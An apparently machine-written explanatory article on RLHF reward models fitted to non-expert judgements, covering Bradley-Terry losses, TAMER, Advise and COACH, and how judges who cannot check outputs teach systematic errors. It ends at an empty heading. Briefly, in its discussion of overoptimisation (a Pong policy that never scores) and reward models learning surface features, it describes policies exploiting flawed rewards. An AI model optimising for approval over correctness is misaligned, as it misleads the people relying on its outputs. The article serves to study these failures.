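# Learning reward functions from non-expert feedback, and what lay judges cannot check

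## What does it mean to teach a system by judging its output?

Learning from human feedback is a group of machine-learning methods in which people train a system by judging what it produces. They look at some of the outputs (a summary, a translation, a short clip of a simulated robot trying to walk) and say how good they are, and a training procedure then makes outputs like the approved ones more likely. They do not have to write rules for the task or perform it themselves. The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. RLHF depends on reward models, which are learned stand-ins for human judgement. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still counts reward models as a central component of language-model alignment, the effort to make such models behave as people intend.

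Many of the people who supply the judgements are lay judges, who evaluate outputs without expert knowledge of the task's subject. Often this does no harm, since anyone can see, for example, that a simulated robot has fallen over. But a lay judge can also approve an output that looks right and is wrong, and training on that approval makes the system more likely to repeat the mistake. How much a system can learn from lay judgements, and at what point they start to teach it mistakes, depends on how the training procedure uses them.

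### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

A policy is the system being trained, described as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions or outputs. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. For a program that plays a video game, the situation is the picture on the screen and the action is a joystick move. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

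A reward is a number that scores an action in a situation, r(s, a). Reinforcement learning is a search by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A video game already computes a score, which serves as the reward.

Most useful tasks have no built-in score, so somebody has to write a reward function, which is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. A simple formula will capture the intention only roughly, and a robot may maximise it without making an edible scrambled egg. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner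 and colleagues, 2024) argues that for many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem, and that in matters of taste a true reward function may not exist. Translation does have a ready-made score, BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. But *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists BLEU among the measures that are poor proxies for what people want and that produce degenerate results when a system optimises them directly.

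The other classical approach is to show the system what to do. Imitation learning covers methods that learn from demonstrations, which are examples of the task done well. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides these methods into two families.

Behaviour cloning copies an expert's actions directly. An engineer records what the expert did in each situation and fits the policy to give those actions high probability, for instance by minimising the average of −log π(a | s) over the recordings. The weakness is that a small mistake takes the system into a situation slightly outside the recordings, where its next action is a little worse, and the errors compound until the system is somewhere the expert never went. One remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the system acts and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches. This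 works well but takes even more of the expert's time.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward behind an expert's actions, then trains a policy on that reward. Gammelli and colleagues use the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly to compare this with behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. Behaviour cloning might yield a policy that turns right at a particular junction because the expert did, but gives the robot no guidance at junctions the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might instead infer a preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which applies anywhere in the city. But many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits them, since it makes every policy equally good. The method therefore needs another principle for choosing among reward functions.

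### When nobody available can do the task well

All of this requires someone who can demonstrate the task well. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) point out that an expert may be unavailable or, for difficult tasks, may not exist. They add that a system built to mimic a person typically gets no better than that person. Christiano and colleagues mention robots with many joints and a very non-human shape, which a person cannot steer well enough to demonstrate anything.

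According to the survey *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), inverse reinforcement learning can sometimes surpass the expert it learns from, because it infers the expert's aim as well as the moves. But the demonstrations must still be good enough to reveal that aim. When demonstrations are of mixed quality, Gammelli and colleagues describe ranking them by total reward and imitating only the top few per cent. This helps, but it requires some way to tell the better demonstrations from the worse ones.

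People can often judge the output of tasks they cannot perform. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares such a judge to a sports coach, who usually cannot match the athlete's performance but whose comments still help. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" might mean requiring less labour or fewer insights, or something closer to the formal sense in which checking a completed sudoku takes less work than solving one.

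Warnell and colleagues provide a small but direct test of whether people can teach only what they can do themselves. Nine people each played two games of Atari bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then spent fifteen minutes telling a learning program how good or bad its play was. Six of the nine ended up with a program that bowled better than they did. On average, the programs passed their trainers after seven minutes of training, and after fifteen they also passed a professional game tester. The study covered only nine people and one game, but its result is hard to explain if people cannot teach beyond their own ability.

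Leike and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions are an exception to the assumption that evaluating an output is easier than producing it. If the whole output is the word "yes", judging it amounts to answering the question. They argue that asking for an explanation as well restores the advantage, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. That seems right for a judge who can follow the explanation and test its steps, but it is much less clear for one who can only tell whether it sounds sensible.

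Whether people can judge an output also depends on its size. Few people could say whether a particular force on a walking robot's joint was a good choice. For this reason, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), asking people which of several stretches of behaviour they prefer is more natural.

### The loop

Putting judgement in place of demonstration gives a training procedure that runs in a loop:

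1. The policy produces outputs.
2. A person judges some of them. The judgement may be a rating of one output on a scale, from thumbs up or down to five stars or more, or a comparison that picks the better of two.
3. The engineers fit a reward network to the judgements. This is a neural network that takes an output and returns a number, and they adjust it until the number predicts how well a person would judge that output.
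4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the predicted score.

The procedure then repeats, because the changed policy produces new kinds of output, and the network's predictions for these may be poor until people have judged some of them. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the steps run at the same time, each feeding the next.

The network is needed because reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, more than people will watch. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and the network's predictions covered the rest. Warnell and colleagues used a simpler method without a separately trained policy, in which the program always took the action with the highest predicted feedback.

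Leike and colleagues separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, and the person deals only with the first. If a system makes two hundred moves and gets a good result, the person approves the result, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm has to work out which moves led to it. The separation also helps engineers diagnose failures, because they can check whether the reward network fails to match the judgements or the policy fails to score well on the network. This check will not catch mistakes in the judgements themselves. If the network matches mistaken judgements perfectly, every part works as designed, and the network extends the mistake to outputs that no person looked at.

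### Who counts as a non-expert?

The word "non-expert" appears throughout this literature, and it covers people who are in quite different positions.

"Non-expert" sometimes means a person with no knowledge of the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues wanted non-expert users to be able to teach a system, and the contractors who made their comparisons did not understand how the method worked. A machine-learning engineer, by contrast, could have adjusted the reward function by hand.

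A person who teaches a system by judging its output sometimes has no skill at the task. Some trainers, for example, taught programs to bowl better than they could themselves. They could still see clearly how each throw had gone, and Warnell and colleagues noticed that the trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen before giving feedback.

Sometimes the person judging the output lacks the knowledge to check it. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) mentions the possibility of collecting cheap translation ratings from "non-experts" who may or may not be bilingual. A rater who reads only one of the two languages cannot check whether the translation matches the source. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule is in much the same position. So is someone who commissions a program, sees it run correctly on the one case they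 try, and cannot read the code.

Judging a system's output and understanding how the system is trained take different knowledge. A professional translator of German who has never heard of reinforcement learning can judge translations from German very well, while a machine-learning researcher who reads no German will judge them badly, however well they understand the training procedure.

Early work on robots and games mostly concerned people who did not know the algorithm or could not do the task, but who could still see failures, such as a simulated robot falling over in a clip. The successes in those fields are therefore good evidence that people can teach what they cannot do, but little evidence about whether they can teach what they cannot check. That problem often arises with advice, code and translation. Leike and colleagues anticipated it in domains too complex for people to evaluate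 directly, and proposed that people would need help with the evaluation.

### A translation example, and three ways to be wrong

In a hypothetical example, a person who reads only English rates translations from German with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The German sentence is "Die Garantie gilt nicht für den Akku" ("The warranty does not apply to the battery").

- Translation A is stiff but faithful: "The guarantee does not have validity for the battery."
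- Translation B is fluent but has dropped the "not": "The warranty covers the battery."

Over many such pairs, the rater approves translations like A 60% of the time and translations like B 70% of the time. The percentages are invented, but this type of error is real. Translation researchers distinguish fluency, whether the text reads well, from adequacy, whether it keeps the meaning. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) includes a test item in which a Spanish sentence about several small screens is translated as "There were several girls in glasses." Someone who reads only the English can't detect the error. The rater's preference is also plausible, because *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot study, found that users reacted more strongly to fluency errors than to adequacy errors.

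Several things are going wrong in the example at once, and they need separate names because they respond to different treatment.

Random error averages out over many judgements. A rater who is generous one day and tired the next may give the same sort of translation a thumbs up on Monday and a thumbs down on Tuesday. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls human rewards "complex and inconsistent signals". With 100 independent ratings of each kind of translation, the gap between the approval rates will be 10 percentage points, give or take about 7 (one standard error), and the faithful kind still has roughly one chance in fifteen of coming out ahead by luck. With 1,000 ratings of each, the standard error shrinks to about 2 points and the chance to about one in a million. The extra ratings reduce the random error as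 they should, but they lead to the near-certain conclusion that B, the less faithful kind, is better.

That is because the preference for B is a systematic error, which goes the same way each time and so does not average out. Some biases do little damage. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* describes a rater who thinks all of a system's outputs are poor. If such a rater lowers every score by about the same amount, A and B keep their order, and anyone who notices the harshness can correct for it. A bias towards smooth English does more damage because it raises B relative to A. Even so, someone who measured the bias, perhaps by having a bilingual person rate a sample, could in principle subtract it.

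The missing "not" is a different problem, because the judge cannot see it at all. Suppose translation C is as fluent as B but correct: "The warranty does not cover the battery." Both sentences are plausible in a warranty, and the rater cannot tell which one matches the German. In this example, the rater therefore approves translations like C 70% of the time as well. The ratings of B and C then follow the same distribution, so however many ratings an engineer collects, distinguishing the correct translation from the one that reverses the meaning requires information from another source.

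## How is a reward network fitted to lay judgements?

The standard method goes back to 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, in which Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips, asked which was better, and fitted a network to the answers. Since nobody supplied rewards for the network to copy, fitting it meant finding rewards that would explain the choices, which requires an assumption about how people choose.

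### From choices to numbers

A judge sees two clips of the policy at work, each one to two seconds long, and can answer that the left is better, that the right is better, that the two are equally good, or that they can't tell. Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length by trial. With very short clips, judges spent most of their time working out what was happening, while with longer ones the judging time grew in proportion to the length. The experimenters used roughly the shortest clips for which this held, 15 to 60 time steps on the robots and 25 on Atari.

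The reward network assigns a number to every time step. Adding the numbers over each clip gives two totals, R₁ and R₂. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts these totals into the chance that a person prefers clip 1:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

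Each recorded answer contributes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that answer. If the network gave one clip a 73% chance of being chosen, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose that clip and 1.31 if the judge chose the other. Training adjusts the network to minimize the sum of these losses, called the cross-entropy loss. A tie counts as half an answer for each clip, which moves the two clips' totals closer together. "Can't tell" answers are left out of the data.

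The fitted rewards therefore reflect whatever influenced the judge's choices. Suppose the English-only rater of the warranty translations picks the fluent but wrong translation B over the stiff but faithful A 60% of the time. The best fit gives B a reward 0.41 higher than A's, because σ(0.41) is about 0.6. The rater can only guess between B and the correct translation C, which is equally fluent, so the best fit gives B and C equal rewards.

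The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them.

### An allowance for random answers

The Bradley-Terry model implies that people almost never make mistakes on easy pairs. At a reward difference of 10, it predicts one wrong answer in about 22,000. But the contractors in these experiments answered with the arrow keys, and someone who is working quickly can press the wrong key on an easy pair as well as on a hard one. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. Half of the random answers fall on each clip, so the predicted probability becomes

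P = 0.9 × σ(R₁ − R₂) + 0.05

and it always stays between 5% and 95%.

Suppose the network gives one clip a reward 5 higher than the other's, and the judge picks the lower-reward clip. Without the allowance, the probability of that answer is 0.0067 and the loss is 5.0. With the allowance, the probability is 0.9 × 0.0067 + 0.05, or 0.056, and the loss is 2.9. The slope of the loss matters even more, because it determines how strongly this answer moves the two rewards closer together.

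| Reward difference | Loss from a contrary answer, no allowance | Loss with allowance | Slope, no allowance | Slope with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

At a difference of 5, the allowance reduces a contrary answer's influence to about a ninth of what it would otherwise be. At a difference of 10, the answer has almost no influence. The allowance changes little on close pairs, where a contrary answer may well be a considered one.

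Discounting answers that contradict the network's predictions is a sensible way to handle random error, but the discount applies whatever the reason for the contradiction. If a judge spots a real flaw in a clip with a high predicted reward, their answer is discounted as much as an answer given by accident. If nearly all the judges share a mistake, the network learns to predict it, and the correct answers of the few who disagree are discounted.

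### Three networks, and the choice of questions

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward networks, usually three, and averaged their rescaled outputs. Each network learned from its own random resample of the comparisons. To check for overfitting, they held back about 37% of the comparisons for each network and tuned the training to keep the loss on those between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the comparisons used for fitting.

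The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips people would judge. It drew about ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each network predict the winner, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. A person's answer is probably more informative when the three networks give the left clip chances of winning of 90%, 50% and 10% than when all three give it 70%. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks picking pairs at random worked better.

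Disagreement between networks shows where the answers so far do not determine the reward, not where the answers are wrong. If judges consistently approve the same error, all three networks will learn to reward it, and the program will be unlikely to ask about it again.

The timing of the questions mattered a great deal. On the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the rest were collected during training at a slowly falling rate. In a separate test, all the labels were collected at the start. On the game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley went on and on. The labels in that test were free of error, since a program had computed them from the game's true score, but they covered only the clumsy early play. This is a small case of overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the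 learned reward after true quality has stopped rising.

### How well it worked

Each robot task and game had a true reward, which Christiano and colleagues hid during training and used afterwards to evaluate the results. They blanked out the score on the Atari screen, and they stopped the simulator from ending an episode when a robot fell over, because the ending would reveal that something had gone wrong. They compared policies trained on human answers with policies trained on error-free answers and policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

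On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 error-free comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. 700 human comparisons were as useful as about 350 to 700 error-free ones. But on a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons worked better than error-free ones, apparently because the instructions told judges to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which helped it learn to walk.

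Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games, for which people made 5,500 comparisons each. Policies trained on human answers usually did about as well as those trained on error-free answers or slightly worse, and often matched policies trained on 40% fewer error-free answers. In the driving game Enduro they beat ordinary reinforcement learning, because judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the true score rises only when a car is overtaken. In Qbert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate. That seems likely, since the same method eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning when it was given error-free answers. The contractors had been instructed to play each game for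 five minutes before judging it, which was evidently not enough for Qbert.

Each result from human feedback comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

Contractors made most of the comparisons, at three to five seconds each, but an author judged two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, for lack of time. The authors also judged all the novel behaviours, for which no reward function existed: a one-legged robot doing backflips (900 comparisons in under an hour), a two-legged one running on a single leg, and a car keeping level with the traffic. The backflip shows that people can teach something they could not write a formula for, but it is not evidence about lay judges.

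The contractors worked from fairly exact criteria. For the Hopper robot, they had to watch a specified joint and prefer the clip in which it moved further to the right, using height as the tiebreaker. The researchers had already decided what counted as good, so the contractors only had to see which clip better met that standard, which is much easier than deciding whether legal advice is sound.

### The torque that nobody could see

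The robot simulators came with reward functions that subtract points for large torques, the turning forces that the motors apply at the joints. Christiano and colleagues note in the appendix that they removed these penalties before running the experiments, because a lay judge watching a clip cannot see torque.

Leaving out the penalties was reasonable in a study of whether the method can recover what people see, but it means that the comparison between human and error-free answers covers only the visible part of the task. With the penalties left in, two clips could look alike but differ in true reward, and a person would have had to guess at a ranking that a program would have got right. The reward network received the policy's actions as input, so it had data relevant to torque. But the human answers would have carried almost no information about how to score torque, beyond any jerkiness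 visible on screen.

The experimenters could delete the invisible part of the reward function because they had the function as a formula. No one could similarly remove the German text from a translation task for a rater who reads only English.

### The same loss, applied to text

For language models, a judge compares two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the usual reward network, which practitioners call a reward model. Engineers take an existing language model and attach a small linear layer, or "head", that turns the model's internal state into a single number. The network reads the prompt and the answer together as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the score comes out at the last token:

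r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, h is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at the last token, and w and b are the weights of the new head. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ( r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

which is the 2017 loss with one score per answer in place of a sum over time steps. Recent work still uses this design with nothing added. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models on questions of cultural propriety, puts a randomly initialised head on two Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and then trains all the weights.

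Some details differ from the robot experiments in ways that affect lay judgements. The standard loss does not allow for random answers, so if the network scores two items 5 apart and the label wrongly favours the lower-scored one, the loss for that pair is the full 5.0. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, engineers usually go through the comparisons only once to avoid overfitting, which should also limit how far the network can memorise wrong labels. The network receives no information about who made the judgement, unlike a feedback-conditioned reward network, which takes a person's earlier feedback as an input.

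The supervision is also coarse. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe discards the network's outputs at every token except the last, so one label covers the whole of a long answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a preference label does not record which quality decided the choice, and argues that Bradley-Terry networks therefore tend to learn surface features that correlate with being preferred. Learning these features is an error if the judge was an expert who chose an answer for its accuracy, but it correctly captures the preferences of a judge who could assess only the surface.

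Engineers have tried to get more information from each judgement. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank four to nine answers per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs from one prompt are so similar that shuffling them into the rest of the data led to overfitting, so OpenAI kept them in one batch and averaged their losses. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference, which trained the reward model to score an answer further above the alternative when the judge strongly preferred it. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which reports both cases, finds that none of the many variants has become standard practice.

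For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, some reward networks learn from correctness labels instead of preferences. An outcome reward model predicts at every token whether the solution will end in the right answer, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. The labels must come from an answer key or from someone who can follow the steps, since a lay judge's preference between two solutions doesn't show whether either is correct.

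### Reward models that write a verdict

The larger change in 2025 and 2026 is the spread of generative reward models. These are language models that receive the prompt and both answers and write which answer is better, sometimes after reasoning. *Reward Auditor* (2025) explains how to get a score from one by taking the logarithm of the probability it gives to the verdict "A". *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a version at the online retailer Shopee that can also declare a tie. When a reference answer is available, the policy earns a reward of 1 if the verdict rates its answer equal to or better than the reference, and 0 otherwise.

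Other designs keep the numerical score but change how the network produces or represents it. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), one model writes reasoning about the answers, and a second model with an ordinary scoring head uses that reasoning to score them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has the network predict a probability distribution over scores, and proves that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case. A distribution could in principle distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the judges love and half reject.

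A more accurate judge can train a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large reference judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. It matched the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce the reference judge's verdicts. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference more often than those that answered straight away. But when the small judges were used to train a story-writing policy, those that answered straight away produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate run, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

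"Better" here means better according to the reference judge, which also answers without reasoning and may share the preferences of other answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different learned judge, it preferred the answer-only policy's stories in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of that policy's stories at its highest-rated point opened with the same line, which a human reader might have marked down. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether reasoning helps or harms. It better supports a narrower point, also made in earlier work, that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not determine how good a policy it will train, because training produces outputs unlike those pairs.

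### Getting by with fewer labels

In the Atari experiments, 5,000 labels took about five hours of work. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of that work at $36, based on the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Many people have since tried to reduce the number of labels a task needs.

One way is to choose the form of the question as well as its subject. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a simulated robot learns to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase. The program groups similar situations and asks mostly about the groups in which recent feedback has contradicted its predictions. It also chooses between formats such as approval, correction and demonstration, based on how much each has revealed so far, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond. The method matched or beat the alternatives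 on four simulated tasks, but it assumes that any feedback it receives is accurate.

Another way is to ask about behaviour that has not happened. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, first train a model of how the environment responds to actions, and then use it to construct imaginary sequences of behaviour for a person to label. Their method, ReQueST, looks for four kinds of sequence:

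- ones on which an ensemble of reward networks disagrees
- ones with the highest predicted reward, to expose behaviour that the network wrongly scores as good
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger
- ones unlike anything labelled so far

In a simple navigation task, the training runs started far from a trap and the test runs started near it. Methods that collected feedback only on behaviour from the training runs never learned that the trap existed, and their policies failed 75% of the time in the test. ReQueST collected feedback on imaginary visits to the trap, and its policy always avoided the trap.

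An imaginary sequence may make no sense to the person judging it. ReQueST has a setting that trades realism against informativeness, and the best value varied by task. In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues got the best results by keeping the sequences fully realistic. All of their "users" were programs with access to the true reward, so we can only guess how confused a real person would be. Asking about the behaviour with the highest predicted reward is a good safeguard against a network's mistakes, but a judge who cannot recognise a mistake will confirm it.

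A reward network can also start learning from labels that no person has to give. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) record 50,000 steps of a policy acting at random and label every step with the lowest reward the task allows. Some of these labels are too low, but only slightly, because random behaviour performs so badly. The reward network trains on these steps before anyone gives feedback. The policy then trains briefly, so that the first clips people see differ from the random behaviour already labelled. Across four existing algorithms and nine simulated tasks, this pre-training significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 combinations and never significantly harmed it. It saves judges from having to reject obvious failures, but it teaches the network little about errors that look like success, because random behaviour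 contains hardly any of them.

Muslimani and Taylor also tested the method on 16 people, and it helped again, with only 40 comparisons for one balancing task and 48 for another. Twelve of the 16 had a background in AI or machine learning, so they were not typical lay judges. But of the 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 that Muslimani and Taylor surveyed, fewer than half tested the algorithm on anyone but the authors, and only 41% of those, or about nine studies, included non-experts.

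## What should a learner take a person's approval to mean?

A comparison ranks one clip above another. When a person watches a single action and presses "good", there is no second clip to compare it with, so the learner's designer has to decide what "good" means. Suppose a robot that is supposed to walk to a door has mostly gone in circles, and now takes a step roughly towards the door. A person who presses "good" may mean that such steps deserve a high mark, that this was the right step to take, or that it was better than what the robot had been doing. Researchers have built algorithms on each of these readings, and the same button presses can teach a robot different things depending on the algorithm.

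### Approval as a quantity to predict

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2008. It assumes that the trainer has in mind a function H(s, a), the approval that action a deserves in situation s. The program learns an estimate of this function, Ĥ, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it does not add up predicted approval over future steps. This makes sense if the trainer's feedback already accounts for where the action leads.

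Deep TAMER, the version with which Warnell and colleagues had people teach programs to bowl, uses a neural network for Ĥ. The loss for one feedback signal h and one recent action is

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

The weight w accounts for the delay in people's reactions. The bowling game ran at about 20 steps a second, and trainers gave roughly one signal every 25 steps, so the program has to work out which steps a signal was about. If an action lasted from t₁ to t₂ and the feedback came at time t, w is the probability that the trainer's delay was between t − t₂ and t − t₁. Deep TAMER treats every delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely, so each signal applies equally to about 76 steps, most of which had no effect on the result of the throw. Over many throws, the regression can separate the relevant steps from the others, because a good throw regularly comes shortly before praise, while irrelevant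 moves come before both praise and criticism.

The assumed delay affected how well the programs learned. Warnell and colleagues also tried a curve that peaks at 0.28 seconds and gives an action three seconds before the signal about 1/1,500 of the peak weight. The programs learned less well with this curve, probably because trainers usually responded two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered.

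Two other changes helped the program learn more from the same amount of the trainers' time. It stored every signal (about 1,000 in a 15-minute session) and repeatedly relearned from them. It had also learned to compress the screen images to 100 numbers in an earlier training stage that didn't involve people. Nine other trainers used the original TAMER on the same game for the same time and taught it nothing useful. Warnell and colleagues attribute this to its linear model, which was too simple for screen images, so the comparison is evidence for using neural networks, not for a particular interpretation of approval.

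### Approval as evidence

Advise, a 2013 algorithm by Shane Griffith and colleagues, treats a person's "good" as evidence that an action is right, while allowing that the person may be mistaken. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues describe Advise as treating feedback as a label of whether the action was optimal.

Suppose the trainer gives the correct verdict with probability C, independently each time, and the action is as likely to be right as wrong before any feedback arrives. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the action is right by C / (1 − C), and each disapproval divides them by the same amount. If Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, the result is

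P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, each approval multiplies the odds by 4. Three net approvals give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of about 0.985. The learner can combine these probabilities with what it has learned from a reward built into the task, so Advise can supplement such a reward as well as replace it.

Only the difference between the number of approvals and disapprovals counts, so 50 approvals and 47 disapprovals give the same probability, 0.985, as 3 approvals and no disapprovals. But a trainer who splits 50 to 47 on one action is clearly not right 80% of the time.

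The assumption of independent errors matters more for lay judges. The English-only rater approves the fluent translation with the missing "not" in 70% of ratings. Ten ratings would typically include seven approvals and three disapprovals, and with C = 0.8 the formula gives a 99.6% probability that the translation is right. The formula is correct when errors are random, but this rater's errors are systematic.

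### Approval as a sign of improvement

The third reading is that "good" means "better than you usually do". MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues based the algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this reading in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a and then carries on as usual, and let V(s) be the average of Q over the actions it usually takes in situation s. The advantage is the difference:

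A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The derivation starts from a standard result about policy gradients. If d(s) is how often the learner visits situation s (with later visits counting for less), the slope of its expected total reward, as the policy's parameters θ change, is

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0, and subtracting V(s) from every Q changes nothing. That leaves the advantage in place of Q. The learner tries only one action at a time, and tries likely actions more often, so dividing by the action's probability makes the average come out right. The update after one action, with step size α, is

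Δθ = α × A(s, a) × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

COACH replaces the advantage A in the policy-gradient update with the person's feedback f. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the algorithm converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage on average. A trainer would need to know the learner's action probabilities to give exactly that feedback, but in practice can only guess them from its behaviour.

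Suppose the robot's three possible actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If it nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +5 and deserves praise. Once it nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −5. The best action also deserves less praise as the robot improves. Its advantage is +5 if the robot chooses between best and worst at random, but only +0.1 if the robot already picks the best 99% of the time. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that professional animal trainers deliberately work this way, rewarding a rough approximation at first and withholding the reward later.

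To find out whether untrained people do the same, they had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels for scolding and a mild electric shock on the negative side and for praise and treats on the positive side.

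The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds, some trainers saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that avoided them but took a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third and last round, every trainer saw the alright dog. The first step of that round was therefore identical for everyone, and trainers gave it the following feedback.

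| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the step if the dog had been bad before and punished it otherwise. The group that had seen a bad dog differed significantly from each of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

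The experiment is good evidence against the assumption that feedback depends only on the action, but weaker evidence that feedback equals the advantage. If feedback equaled the advantage, the dog that had got worse would have drawn the harshest feedback. Instead, the dog that always did alright drew the harshest feedback for an alright step, even though that step had an advantage of zero. The trainers seem to have judged the dog partly against its past behavior and partly against the task they had been set.

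Two earlier virtual animal-training experiments, reported in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), also suggest that people use feedback to comment on actions rather than to give the learner rewards to maximise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* that how people teach depends on what they expect of the learner. If so, a single way of interpreting approval may not suit every trainer.

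### What goes wrong under the wrong reading

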